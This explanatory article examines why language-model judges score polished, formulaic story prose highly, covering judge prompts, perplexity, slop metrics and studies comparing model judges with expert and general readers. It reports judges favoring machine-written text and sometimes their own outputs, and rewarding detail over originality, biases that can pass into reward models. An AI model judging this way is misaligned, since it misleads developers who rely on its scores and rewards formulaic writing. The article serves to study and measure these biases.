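# Why language model judges favor polished, formulaic and machine-like prose

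## How a language model judges a story, and what makes prose formulaic

A large language model is a program that has learned to predict what comes next in text from a very large body of examples. These models are known mostly for writing, but they can also grade writing. A developer gives a model a story and some instructions, and the model, called a model judge in this role, returns a score. Model judges now score creative writing on public leaderboards and during the training of newer models.

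In several experiments, language model judges rewarded polished, formulaic, machine-like prose more than human readers did. In others, ordinary readers also liked stories written by language models. These results disagree partly because researchers use "formulaic" and "prefer" to mean several different things, which they measure in different ways.

### What goes into a verdict

A model judge works from a prompt that contains the instructions, the story, and usually the required answer format. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general guide to building such systems, gives a typical example, which describes the model as an expert evaluator and asks for written reasoning followed by a rating from 1 to 10. The result is an absolute score, which rates one text on a fixed scale. In a pairwise choice, the judge instead receives two texts, labeled A and B, and names the better one.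 *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines this kind of judge as a function that takes an instruction and two responses and returns one of the two, without indicating how much better it is.

Most prompts for judging creative work add a rubric, a list of what to look for. The rubric in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) names creativity, relevance and language quality. It gives adequate work a mark of 4 to 5 and "masterfully written" work 8 to 10, and its middle band describes writing that is "not particularly creative or polished". Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) tried several prompts in *LitBench*, a collection of paired Reddit stories for testing and training judges. One prompt lists imagery, tension, pattern, energy and insight, and another asks whether grammar, style and structure are polished. A judge that rewards polish under such instructions is at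 least partly following them.

Some systems split the verdict into small questions. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) one model writes a list of criteria for the task, a judge answers yes (1) or no (0) to each, and a weighted average turns the answers into a score:

score = Σ wₖaₖ / Σ wₖ

where aₖ is the answer to criterion k and wₖ its weight. A story that meets criteria of weight 3 and 2 and fails one of weight 1 gets 5/6, or 0.83.

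What a result means depends on whether judges score each story separately or choose between two. *UniCreative* (2026) argues for pairwise choices because "8/10" is ambiguous when nothing defines what an 8 looks like. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, describes a benchmark that switched from scores to pairs on its *Lech Mazur Writing* page. Originally, each model wrote 500 short stories around ten assigned elements, and seven model judges scored every story from 0 to 10 on a 16-question rubric. Later versions use pairwise choices, which rate models relative to others in the pool, so a model's rating can change even if its stories don't. Epoch AI therefore froze its copy of the old scores and kept them separate from the new ratings. Comparisons between experiments need similar care, since a half-point difference on a five-point scale is not the same measure as a 60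 percent win rate. Judges comparing pairs can also favor whichever text comes first, so Fein and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

### Why developers use model judges for stories

A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it cannot check a story, because one prompt has countless good answers. Human experts can judge stories, but Fein and colleagues point out that they cost far too much at the scale on which models produce text. The same paper cites a 1982 finding by the psychologist Teresa Amabile that expert readers agree closely when they rank creative prose and poetry, which suggests that a judge can be right or wrong about a story's quality even without a single correct answer.

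The stakes rise when the verdicts feed back into training. Developers first train a raw model to predict text, and then put it through post-training, which turns it into an assistant by means of example answers and preference data (records of which of two responses someone preferred). Often they use the preference data to build a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then train the assistant to earn high scores. Fein and colleagues trained one kind of reward model with this loss, the quantity that training pushes down:

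loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

If the preferred story scores 2 and the other scores 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the model to avoid the higher loss.

A model can be trained for creative writing without any human preference data, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) did using pairwise rewards. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) includes a prompt for condensing an expert grader's critiques and scores into a rubric that a cheaper, weaker model can apply during training on short stories. If the weaker model favors a certain kind of sentence, training rewards the writing model for producing it.

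### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how hard a given language model finds a text to predict. The model reads the text token by token (a token is a word or part of one) and assigns each token a probability given everything before it. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

This example uses invented probabilities and counts each word as one token. It scores only the four words that complete a sentence beginning "Her voice was".

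| Ending | Probability of each word | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| barely above a whisper | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.072 | 1.9 |
| mostly gravel and apology | 0.01, 0.02, 0.25, 0.002 | 0.0000001 | 56.2 |

With the stock phrase, the model is about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing between two equally likely words, compared with 56 for the unusual phrase. Ending the stock phrase with "refrigerator", which has a probability of 0.0001, is enough to raise its perplexity to 18.8. In a thousand-word story, that one word would barely change the perplexity.

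Prose can have low perplexity because it is clear and grammatical, which makes it easier to predict than garbled prose. One proposed explanation for judges' preferences, familiarity bias, is that they favor low-perplexity text whoever wrote it. A rival explanation, self-preference, is that a judge favors its own writing more than its quality warrants.

### The traits that make prose formulaic

Formulaic prose repeats the same words, sentence patterns, plot shapes and endings. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for 20,000 stories, with prompts as bare as "Write a story." One story, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, is about an obsidian lighthouse and its keeper, Elias, a man "composed of salt, solitude, and the rhythmic ticking of gears". The name and setting are as well worn as the ornate style, which shows how these traits occur together.

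*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) measures how much models overuse certain words and phrases by dividing a pattern's frequency in a model's stories by its frequency in human text. For Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model of that year, the ratio was 2,882 for "shimmered" and 3,833 for "unsettlingly". Stock phrases are also overused, such as "voice barely above a whisper" and versions of a heart hammering against ribs, which the model used 1,192 times as often as people did. The sentence frame "It's not X, it's Y" appeared at only 6.3 times the human rate, and only in some models. The largest ratios can be misleading, because a word that people almost never write gets an enormous ratio even if the model uses it a modest number of times.

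Recurring names are the easiest trait to see. "Elias" appears in 26.5 percent of Hamilton and Mimno's stories, and a lighthouse appears in 51.2 percent. At least one of 11 words, including "Mara", "Elara", "keeper" and "clockmaker", appears in 88.3 percent of the stories. "Elias" occurs 2,428 times per million words in the stories, compared with 2.7 times per million in a corpus of 2,700 contemporary novels.

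Regular structure can mean paragraphs of nearly equal length, or a plot that always runs from a lonely craftsman to a mysterious visitor to a lesson. Repeated plots are hard to count by machine, so *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) asked annotators which of two stories was closer in narrative to a third. Model-written stories were consistently more alike than human stories written from the same Reddit prompts, and raising the randomness of the models' word choice did little to change that.

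Hopeful endings are even harder to detect. Suppose a story ends when a widow who has avoided her husband's workshop all winter lifts the latch, and light falls across the bench. No single word marks that ending as hopeful, so someone has to read it and label it.

Researchers only partly know where these habits come from. Hamilton and Mimno searched the training data of OLMo 3, an open model whose training data is public. Their 11 words were rare in the web text that trained the raw model. In the post-training data, 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained at least one of them, and the share rose from 3.0 percent in the example answers to 8.0 percent in the preference data and 10.9 percent in the final stage of reinforcement learning (training by reward). They suspect that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content and toward the blandest of the remaining stories, but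 they did not test this. Perplexity depends on the model as well as the text, so the same prose can be predictable to one model and not to another. A raw model would probably give the name "Elara" a low probability, while the assistant trained from it may give it a high probability as a heroine's name.

### Counting the traits

*SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) measured "slop", the popular word for repetitive machine prose, in 19,928 outputs from 18 models. It covers four traits: excess length, repeated openings, even paragraphs and fixed expressions. The 112 tasks were emails, essays, workplace chat and social posts, so the results do not apply directly to fiction.

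For repeated openings, each model answered each task up to ten times, and the scorer compared the first five words. If p is the share of answers with the most common opening and N the number of answers, the score for one task is

100 × (p − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

The score for repeated openings is 0 when all ten openings differ, 56 when six match and 100 when all ten are identical. Mistral Large scored 91.2 overall and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 24.8. For paragraph rhythm, the scorer compared the spread of paragraph lengths with the spread in human writing. This measure separated the models only in email, because the blog and Twitter collections had no usable paragraph breaks and every model varied its paragraph lengths more than people did in workplace chat.

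In the count of fixed expressions, the typical model used "delve" and "tapestry" no more often than people did. "Not X but Y" forms were also at or below the human rate in email, chat and social posts, which seems at odds with the ratio that Paech and colleagues found in fiction by older models. Models did use more em dashes, averaging between 1.5 and 16.5 per 1,000 words, while every human collection averaged below 0.05. But the human texts were old emails, blogs, tweets and Discord messages, where few people bothered to type the character. On a standard measure of varied vocabulary, every model scored higher than the human texts in all 72 comparisons, so machine prose can have a varied vocabulary even when its openings are repetitive.

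Roongta and colleagues chose their own weights to combine the four traits, and the resulting ranking is fragile. When they resampled the tasks, only Mistral Large kept the same rank. The separate counts are therefore more useful than the total. They also declare a competing interest, because they work for a company that sells an AI email client.

Stories themselves are the subject of Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. They took about 200 ordinary stories from each of 20 models, in four languages, and asked how likely two characters drawn at random are to share a name. With N characters in all, and name i occurring cᵢ times, the probability is

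Slop Ratio = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Suppose ten characters include four Elaras, two Eliases and four people with names of their own. Of the 90 ordered pairs of characters, 12 share the name Elara and 2 share the name Elias, so the ratio is 14/90, or 0.16. The models averaged 0.073, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached 0.188. In the English stories, Elara accounted for 18.0 percent of named characters, while Jacob, the most common name in the US register for 2008, accounted for 0.7 percent of births.

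The formula needs no list of suspect names, which matters because a model's favorites can change. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues forbade each model its 20 favorite names, new favorites emerged. Gemma 3 27B, a larger version of the model in *Antislop*, named 44 characters Hemlock. A count of Elaras alone would have missed the new names. Models also repeat sentence openings, though less severely. The most common opening of a story made up between 2.7 and 4.4 percent of all openings for the median model, and 22 percent for the worst.

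### Three claims that need different evidence

"Model judges like machine prose" can mean at least three things, and each could be true while the others are false.

Favoring machine-like prose can mean that judges prefer machine-written text to human text. Testing this requires human and machine stories of similar length, written from the same prompts, with the judges not told who wrote each story. It also requires several judges and several writing models, because a judge that favors only its own stories shows self-preference, not a general preference for machine text. Even if judges strongly favored the machine stories, those stories might simply be better.

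A preference for machine-like prose can mean that judges reward particular traits, such as ornate words or a hopeful ending. Comparing high-scoring stories with low-scoring ones can't show whether a judge rewards a given trait, because the traits tend to occur together. The convincing test is to change only one trait in a story, such as by renaming Elara to Janet or making the adjectives plainer, and see whether the score changes. This kind of preference doesn't depend on who wrote the story, so a judge could reward ornate prose in Victorian novels without preferring machine-written text.

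Or it can mean that judges reward what readers dislike. Testing this requires readers and judges to answer the same question about the same texts. The choice of readers matters too, because expert readers, who have trained in writing or literature, may want different things from general readers, who have not. Counting traits doesn't show what either group likes. Roongta and colleagues treat machine authorship, measurable style and perceived slop as separate targets, and their public vote was too noisy to show whether the counts match what people notice. The two are likely to differ, because much of what makes this prose formulaic is repetition across stories, and a person or model that reads a single story about Elias and his lighthouse can't tell how many others resemble it.

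## Two hundred short stories scored by Llama 3.3 and by 115 readers

Tutone (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of LLM Creativity Evaluation*, had a model judge and human readers rate the same short stories, some written by people and some by language models. The judge strongly favored the machine-written stories, while the readers rated the two sets about equally.

### The stories, the readers and the judge

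The human stories came from WritingPrompts, a collection from a Reddit forum where users write stories based on premises that others post. The researchers picked 100 stories at random, then picked a separate set of 100 premises and gave 20 to each of five models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The models had to write between 200 and 500 words and vary the length, since a model given the same instructions repeatedly tends to write stories of nearly the same length.

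The readers and Llama 3.3 scored each story from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions. Six concern the ideas and the voice: novelty, originality, surprise, flexibility (a variety of themes or viewpoints), authenticity and value. Fluency means smooth, grammatical prose, and elaboration means rich detail. Effectiveness and usefulness concern how well the story answers its premise, and the last dimension is overall creativity.

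Neither the readers nor the judge knew who had written each story. The 115 readers included professors, students and people outside universities, and a website showed them one random story at a time. Together they submitted 441 ratings, an average of 2.21 per story.

The judge was Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. In early tests it scored all 11 dimensions in one answer, and the scores tended to rise and fall together. A smooth but derivative story could score higher for originality because it had just scored well for fluency. The researchers therefore made a separate call for each dimension, giving the judge only the story and that dimension's definition. They ran each call three times, for a total of 33 calls per story and 6,600 overall.

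### Perfect scores and the ceiling effect

For overall creativity, readers gave the human stories an average of 3.16 and the machine stories 3.27. They also rated the two sets similarly on most other dimensions. Llama gave every machine story 5.00 on six of the 11 dimensions.

This is a ceiling effect, in which scores cluster at the top of the scale. If all 20 stories by Claude and all 20 by Mistral get a 5 for some quality, the scores can't show which model writes better or which of the 40 stories is best. They also can't show how far above the human stories the judge would have rated the machine ones on a longer scale.

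Model judges can be fairly good at comparing writers, so losing that comparison matters. *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, 2024) had small models and ChatGPT score 1,056 stories written from the same Reddit premises. The judges agreed only weakly to moderately with people about single stories, but very closely about which writing systems were better on average, because errors on single stories tend to cancel out. Those systems were early ones such as GPT-2, and may have differed more in quality than current models do. Averaging also cannot rank five writers when all of them have perfect scores.

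The wording of the prompt may explain some of the pile-up. A 5 meant "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence for the aspect" and a 1 meant no evidence or evidence against it, whereas the study's general scale measured quality, from "poor" to "excellent". A 400-word story with two vivid descriptions contains clear evidence of elaboration, even if a reader would call the descriptions ordinary and give them a 3.

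The sampling settings probably made it worse. A model judge has a probability for each possible mark, and the temperature setting controls how often it picks a less likely one. The researchers used a temperature of 0.2, which raises each probability to the fifth power and then rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose the judge puts 70 percent on a 5 and 30 percent on a 4:

0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) = 0.168 / 0.1705 = 0.986

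The judge would now pick the 5 in 98.6 percent of calls. A second setting, top-p, was 0.95, which normally keeps only the smallest group of options that covers 95 percent of the probability. Here that group is just the 5, so the judge would give the story a 5 on all three runs even if it was quite uncertain about the score.

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, proposed recovering that uncertainty by multiplying each possible mark by its probability and adding up the results. This gives 4.7 in this example, and it replaces the single mark that the judge writes. They also measured how often ties occur in pairs of answers to general prompts where one answer was known to be preferred. On a five-point scale, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored the preferred answer higher in 50.1 percent of pairs and equal or higher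 in 92.6 percent, so about 42 percent were ties. A ten-point scale cut ties to about 27 percent, but the model also scored the wrong answer higher more often.

Some judges bunch their scores more than others. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several models scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used most of the scale, while Alibaba's Qwen3 models gave scores close to 10. Rewording the prompt for the GPT-OSS judges moved their scores up or down but barely changed their ranking of the solutions. Another judge might therefore have given Tutone's machine stories more widely spread scores, even with the same instructions.

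### What the judge counted as creative

A judge can be too generous and still put stories in the right order. To check this, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two rankings of the same items:

ρ = cov(R, S) / (sd(R) × sd(S))

Here R is the judge's ranking of the stories, S is the readers' ranking, cov is their covariance and sd is the standard deviation. The result is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. When the judge gives every story the same score on a dimension, the standard deviation of its ranks is zero and the formula is undefined, so the researchers had to drop such dimensions from their analysis of the machine stories.

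The human stories got more varied scores. On these, the judge's scores for elaboration, or richness of detail, correlated somewhat with the readers' (0.31), but its scores for surprise had almost no correlation with theirs (0.01).

These figures are less precise than they look. With 100 stories, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 0.12 to 0.48 for elaboration and −0.19 to 0.21 for surprise. The readers add more noise, because most stories had only two or three ratings at best and general readers disagree a lot. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), college-educated readers barely agreed with one another about writing quality, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.08. Suppose that any two readers' marks correlate at 0.1. The average of 2.21 readers then correlates with the average of a very large group at

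√(2.21 × 0.1 / (1 + 1.21 × 0.1)) = 0.44

Even a judge that perfectly matched the wider public would score only about 0.44 against this panel, so 0.31 is respectable. Noise could also hide modest agreement about surprise, though it is unlikely to hide strong agreement.

Readers who called a story creative also tended to find it novel, surprising and valuable, whereas the judge's creativity marks rose and fell mainly with its marks for elaboration. The prompt defined creativity as ingenuity and imagination, with ideas combined in a unique way, and didn't mention detail. The judge gave each mark in a separate call, so the link can't come from one mark influencing the next.

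Still, the correlation doesn't show that detail caused the high marks, because detailed stories may also be more imaginative. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* by removing the detail. They used the Alternate Uses Task, a standard creativity test in which people list unusual uses for an object, here a shoe or a fork. Eighty-one students and GPT-4o produced 4,813 ideas. Two trained human raters and three automatic judges, including GPT-4o, scored them for originality. The automatic judges then scored the ideas again with each reduced to its core. For example, a shoe filled with sand, pebbles and a toothpick rake became "portable Zen garden".

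| Who had the idea | Human raters, full answer | GPT-4o, full answer | GPT-4o, core idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.99 | 3.49 | 2.06 |
| More creative students | 2.11 | 3.07 | 2.78 |
| Less creative students | 1.96 | 2.37 | 2.04 |

Without the extra words, GPT-4o's ideas lost 1.43 points and fell well behind those of the more creative students. Scores from the other two judges, which had been trained on human ratings, shifted in the same direction, though for one of them the more creative students' lead fell just short of statistical significance. Some of the students' lead comes from the method, because each judge's own scores determined which students counted as more creative. The human raters also never scored the shortened ideas, so detail may have impressed them too. And a use for a shoe can be cut to three words and still make sense, but a story can't. Still, the experiment supports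 the view that a judge asked to score originality may be rewarding detail.

### Predictable prose

Tutone's abstract says that the judge "consistently favors AI-generated texts over human unpredictability". The scores support the claim that the judge prefers machine stories, but they don't show whether the human stories lost marks for being unpredictable.

The researchers measured perplexity with Llama 3 8B, a small raw model. Among the human stories, the judge's scores fell slightly as perplexity rose, but so did the readers' scores, on almost every dimension and most of all on fluency and effectiveness. This is probably because spelling mistakes and clumsy sentences raise perplexity and also annoy readers. Among the machine stories, readers' scores did not noticeably change with perplexity, and the judge's scores rose very slightly with it. If the judge had a familiarity bias, we would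 expect its scores to fall, although they were so close to the maximum that there was little variation to measure.

Readers also gave higher marks to human stories with more repetitive grammar. The researchers replaced each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and measured how much a file-compression program could shrink the result. Stories that shrank more scored higher on every dimension, especially elaboration and creativity. Readers may have preferred longer stories rather than formulaic prose, since longer texts usually compress better.

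### Machine-text preference without self-preference

The scores show a general preference for machine-written text. The study calls this self-preference, but the judge was a Llama model and none of the five writers was.

A model's preference for its own text is easy to confuse with a preference for machine-written text in general. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked models to choose between products based on two descriptions, one written by a person and one by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. An early version of the paper had the subtitle "Large Language Models Favor Their Own Generated Content", although most of the judges had written none of the text. Llama 3 70B chose the product with GPT-4's description 89 percent of the time in one version of the test. Human research assistants, who didn't know which description was which, preferred GPT-4's 28 percent of the time.

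Separating the two biases requires models that act as both writers and judges. Laurito and colleagues later ran such a test, with the same five models in both roles, and Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed the results. The share of choices in which judge j prefers writer i's text to the human text is

share = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ (only if i = j)

where μ is the overall level, aᵢ is how appealing writer i is to every judge, bⱼ is how much judge j likes machine text in general, and γ is the extra that a judge gives its own writing. Over 21,828 choices between descriptions of products, research papers and films, γ was 0.019, or about two percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.008 to 0.046. A true value of five points would almost certainly have shown up. Meanwhile all five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 percent of the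 time, compared with 36 percent for people.

Film summaries are the closest of these texts to stories, and γ was larger for them, at 0.054, though chance could still explain it. The models all date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin declares a competing interest, as the owner of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. Tutone's one judge was not among the five writers, so that study can't measure γ.

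Model judges don't prefer a story merely because a machine wrote it. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* (2023), Chiang and Lee had several models judge 200 human-written stories from Reddit and 200 stories by GPT-2. ChatGPT scored the human stories 2.44 for enjoyment and GPT-2's 1.59. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 also preferred the human stories, as did three English teachers. GPT-2 often wrote incoherently, but a judge that favored machine authorship alone would have preferred its stories anyway. Llama's preference in the 2026 stories must therefore come from something that newer models do and GPT-2 didn't, possibly polish, detail or basic competence.

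### Other explanations for the gap

Readers scored the human and machine stories almost equally, with no preference for the human ones, while the judge strongly favored the machine stories. This is a smaller error than reversing the readers' verdict, which the judge would have done if they had preferred the human stories, as readers do in some other studies. The human stories were amateur work from a forum, so the near tie is weak evidence of how machine stories compare with the best human writing.

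Chiang and Lee's human and machine stories were written from the same 200 premises. Tutone's stories were not matched this way, so weaker premises in one set could have lowered its scores for surprise or novelty. Random selection makes a large imbalance unlikely, and a difference in premises should have affected the readers' scores as well as the judge's.

Translation is a more serious problem. Of the 115 readers, 105 were native Italian speakers, and the website offered every story in both English and Italian. Each model translated its own stories, and Gemini 3 Pro, one of the five writers, translated the human ones. Anyone who read a Reddit story in Italian was reading Gemini's sentences. A good translation would remove typos and fix awkward phrasing, whereas the judge, if it worked from the English originals, scored them with every mistake intact. This could account for part of the gap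 without any bias in the judge. The website recorded which language each reader used, so the researchers could check whether those who read in English rated the human stories lower.

The other open question is how much these results depend on using Llama as the judge. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) compared three model judges with human annotators on 200 stories, using qualities such as logic and completeness. Scores from Google's Gemini 3 Flash had an average correlation of 0.44 with the annotators' median score, about the same as the 0.40 between one annotator and the other two. Two smaller open-weight models built for evaluation reached only 0.25 and 0.30. People probably agree more easily on those qualities than on surprise, but a stronger judge might well have come closer to Tutone's readers than Llama did.

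## Expert and general readers compared with model judges

Tutone's study averaged the marks of a mixed group of readers, which can hide disagreement among them. If trained readers dislike machine stories and everyone else likes them, the average will be close to a tie, and a model judge that disagrees with it may still agree with one of the two groups.

### One set of stories, three groups of raters

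In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024) gave the same very short stories to expert readers, general readers and model judges. Sixty UK residents and 60 language models each wrote four stories of at most five sentences, with each story based on three given words. Some sets of words were closely related ("petrol, diesel, pump") and others were not ("organ, empire, comply"). The instructions ruled out the obvious plot, so a writer given "stamp, letter, send" could not have someone post a letter. After the researchers removed one participant and any stories that were far too short or too long, 431 stories remained.

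The experts were two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience, so their expertise was modest. They rated every story. The 96 general readers, recruited online, rated 273 of the stories, with five readers per story. The model judges were versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4. All three groups used a five-point scale and did not know who had written each story.

| Quality | Experts: human / machine stories | General readers: human / machine stories | Model judges: human / machine stories |
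|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.58 / 2.33 | 2.45 / 3.65 | 2.41 / 4.26 |
| Originality | 3.96 / 2.70 | 2.48 / 3.47 | 2.33 / 4.22 |
| Surprise | 3.20 / 1.68 | 2.21 / 2.96 | 2.01 / 3.74 |
| Effectiveness | 3.87 / 2.17 | 2.70 / 3.33 | 2.86 / 4.14 |

The experts preferred the human stories on every quality, while the general readers and the model judges preferred the machine stories on every quality.

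General readers and model judges disagreed about how much the human and machine stories differed in quality. Their marks for the human stories were at most 0.20 points apart, but the judges marked the machine stories 0.61 to 0.81 points higher than the readers did.

The readers' marks for the human stories were about the same as the judges', which is evidence against carelessness as the reason for the readers' smaller gap. Random marks pull an average toward the middle of the scale, so careless marking should also have raised those marks toward 3. Two differences in method may matter more: the researchers used the median of the five readers' marks but the mean of the three judges' marks, and the readers saw only part of the collection. Neither seems likely to produce a discrepancy this large on all four qualities.

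The judges' results in the four rows of the table are not independent findings. Their marks for the different qualities had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, so a judge that rated a story as creative almost always rated it as surprising too. For general readers, the correlations were 0.64 to 0.74. Tutone's separate call for each quality was meant to prevent this spillover.

The readers and model judges also guessed whether a person or a machine had written each story. The experts were right 94 percent of the time, general readers 81 percent and model judges 71 percent. The experts may therefore have marked some machine stories down because they recognized them as machine-written. General readers usually spotted the machine stories too, but still rated them as more creative, apparently even when they found them overwritten. Asked how they had told the two apart, some described machine stories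 as "verbose" and having "no depth", with "lots of pointless adjectives".

Self-preference explains little here, since only 8 of the 60 writing models came from the same families as the judges (GPT, Claude and Gemini). A bigger limitation is that all the writing models date from 2024 or earlier. The best were models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rest included a Llama model with one billion parameters and a model built for programming. The experts therefore gave their low marks to a mixed group of old models, many of them small, and not to the writing of today's leading models.

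### Novelty, length and repetition

Ismayilzada and colleagues also used software to measure the stories. The human stories scored higher on novelty, surprise and diversity. The machine stories were longer and had more elaborate sentences, with more nouns and adjectives.

The measure of diversity is the easiest to interpret. A program turns each story into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares it with every other story written from the same words:

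diversity of story s = average of (1 − similarity between s and each other story)

If a story has a similarity of 0.9 to half of the others and 0.8 to the rest, its diversity is 0.15. Machine stories scored lower because they often reused magical transformations and mysterious transactions. They also repeated phrases such as "in the heart of the", which appeared 33 times, and "the heart of a bustling", which appeared 13 times. The most repeated five-word phrases in the human stories appeared twice.

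Novelty is harder to interpret. The program measures how far apart in meaning a story's main words are, on average, and compares the result with the average for the whole collection:

novelty = 2 × |D(story) − D(all stories)|

Suppose the collection's average is 0.30. A story that jumps between unrelated things might have a value of 0.32 and a novelty of 0.04. A story that never strays from its topic, with a value of 0.28, would have the same novelty, because the formula ignores whether a value is above or below the average. This may be why stories built on closely related words counted as more novel than those built on distant ones. The measure of surprise has a similar problem, because it records how much the spread of meanings changes from one sentence to the next, which isn't the same as a twist in the plot.

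The researchers then tested which measures predicted each group's creativity marks. For experts, diversity was by far the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.56. Its coefficient was −0.32 for general readers and −0.58 for model judges, so both gave higher marks to stories that resembled the others. Both also gave higher marks to stories with more distinct words (coefficients of 0.37 and 0.42), which made almost no difference to the experts' marks. Novelty did not predict the experts' marks at all, although the paper describes those marks as broadly in line with its automatic measures.

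The analysis can't show that general readers and model judges like long, familiar stories, because it doesn't account for who wrote each story. Machine stories were longer and more alike, so a group that preferred them for any other reason, such as correct grammar, would produce the same coefficients. A better analysis would compare only the machine stories to see whether the longer or more typical ones did best.

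The number of stories each group read may also explain part of the gap between experts and general readers. Each expert read all 431 stories, while the average general reader read about 14. The experts may have marked down phrases like "bustling city" because they kept seeing them, while the general readers read too few stories to notice the repetition. Giving a few general readers the whole collection would show how much of the experts' distaste comes from training and how much from reading many similar stories.

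### Writing graduates and fine-tuned models

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, ran a harder test with better human writers and stronger experts. Graduates of leading US creative writing programs and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Twenty-eight readers with graduate training in writing and 516 college-educated general readers then compared a human excerpt with a machine excerpt, shown in random order, without being told which was which. They chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style.

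The study reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 75 percent chance has odds of 3. The odds ratio here divides the odds that readers choose the machine's excerpt by the odds that they choose the human's. A value of 1 means no preference, and a value below 1 favors the human writers. Since a reader has to choose one excerpt or the other, a machine that wins a share p of the pairs has

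odds ratio = (p / (1 − p)) ÷ ((1 − p) / p) = (p / (1 − p))²

Experts strongly preferred the human writers on writing quality, choosing them by a little under three to one. The odds ratio of 0.13 makes this look like nearly eight to one because it is the square of the machine's odds of winning a pair. The odds themselves are the square root, 0.36, which gives the machine about 27 percent of the pairs (0.36 / 1.36).

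| Question | Readers | Prompted models: odds ratio (machine's share) | Fine-tuned model: odds ratio (machine's share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing quality | Experts | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Writing quality | General readers | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Closeness to the author's style | Experts | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Closeness to the author's style | General readers | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

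When the models worked only from instructions and sample passages, general readers preferred their writing and experts preferred the human writing. Ismayilzada and colleagues found the same split, although the general readers' preference was much weaker here, at 57 percent to 43. The preference may have been stronger in the earlier study because its human writers were ordinary members of the public.

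Experts also agreed with each other much more than general readers did. For writing quality, kappa was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers. Given the shares in the table, these values mean that two experts would choose the same side in roughly 77 percent of pairs, and two general readers in roughly 55 percent. The general readers' overall preference for machine writing is real, because there were enough of them to measure it well, but it is of little help in predicting what any one reader will choose.

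The results changed after fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of texts. The researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors. Experts then chose the machine's excerpt slightly more often than the human's for quality, and far more often for style. General readers also shifted toward the machine's excerpts, and still favored them by a wider margin than the experts did.

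So the experts mostly objected to how the prompted models wrote, and much less to machine writing in general. Results from an AI detector, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, support this. It flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts and 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, experts were much less likely to choose those the detector rated as more likely to be machine-written, while general readers were not. Clichés and other measurable features of style accounted for only 16.4 percent of this effect on experts, so most of what they disliked is still unexplained.

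The experts may have been biased toward the human excerpts, because they came from the same group of graduates who wrote them. Nobody judged their own work, but they may have acquired the same taste in similar workshops. If that taste were simply loyalty to their peers' style, however, the experts should not have favored writing from fine-tuned models.

The study's main results don't include a model judge, so they can't show directly whether judges resemble expert or general readers. Its texts would be very good for testing this. Both groups of readers favored machine writing more after the models were fine-tuned. If a model judge scored the fine-tuned excerpts below the prompted ones, its scores would conflict with both groups' preferences, and "judges have popular taste" would no longer be an adequate description.

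### Two profiles of reader

The split between trained and untrained readers also appears across older studies, though less clearly. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) lists six earlier comparisons with conflicting results. Average readers rated machine writing above human writing, even above Shakespeare in one study, while literary experts rated professional human writers higher. To explain the conflict, the paper combines five collections totaling 1,471 stories and film synopses and 101 readers.

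They described each text by 17 features, including sentence length, variety of vocabulary, how the emotional tone changes, and how predictable the text is to a small Llama model. In the simple version of their theory, reader j's liking for text i is a weighted sum:

liking = Σ w_jf × x_if

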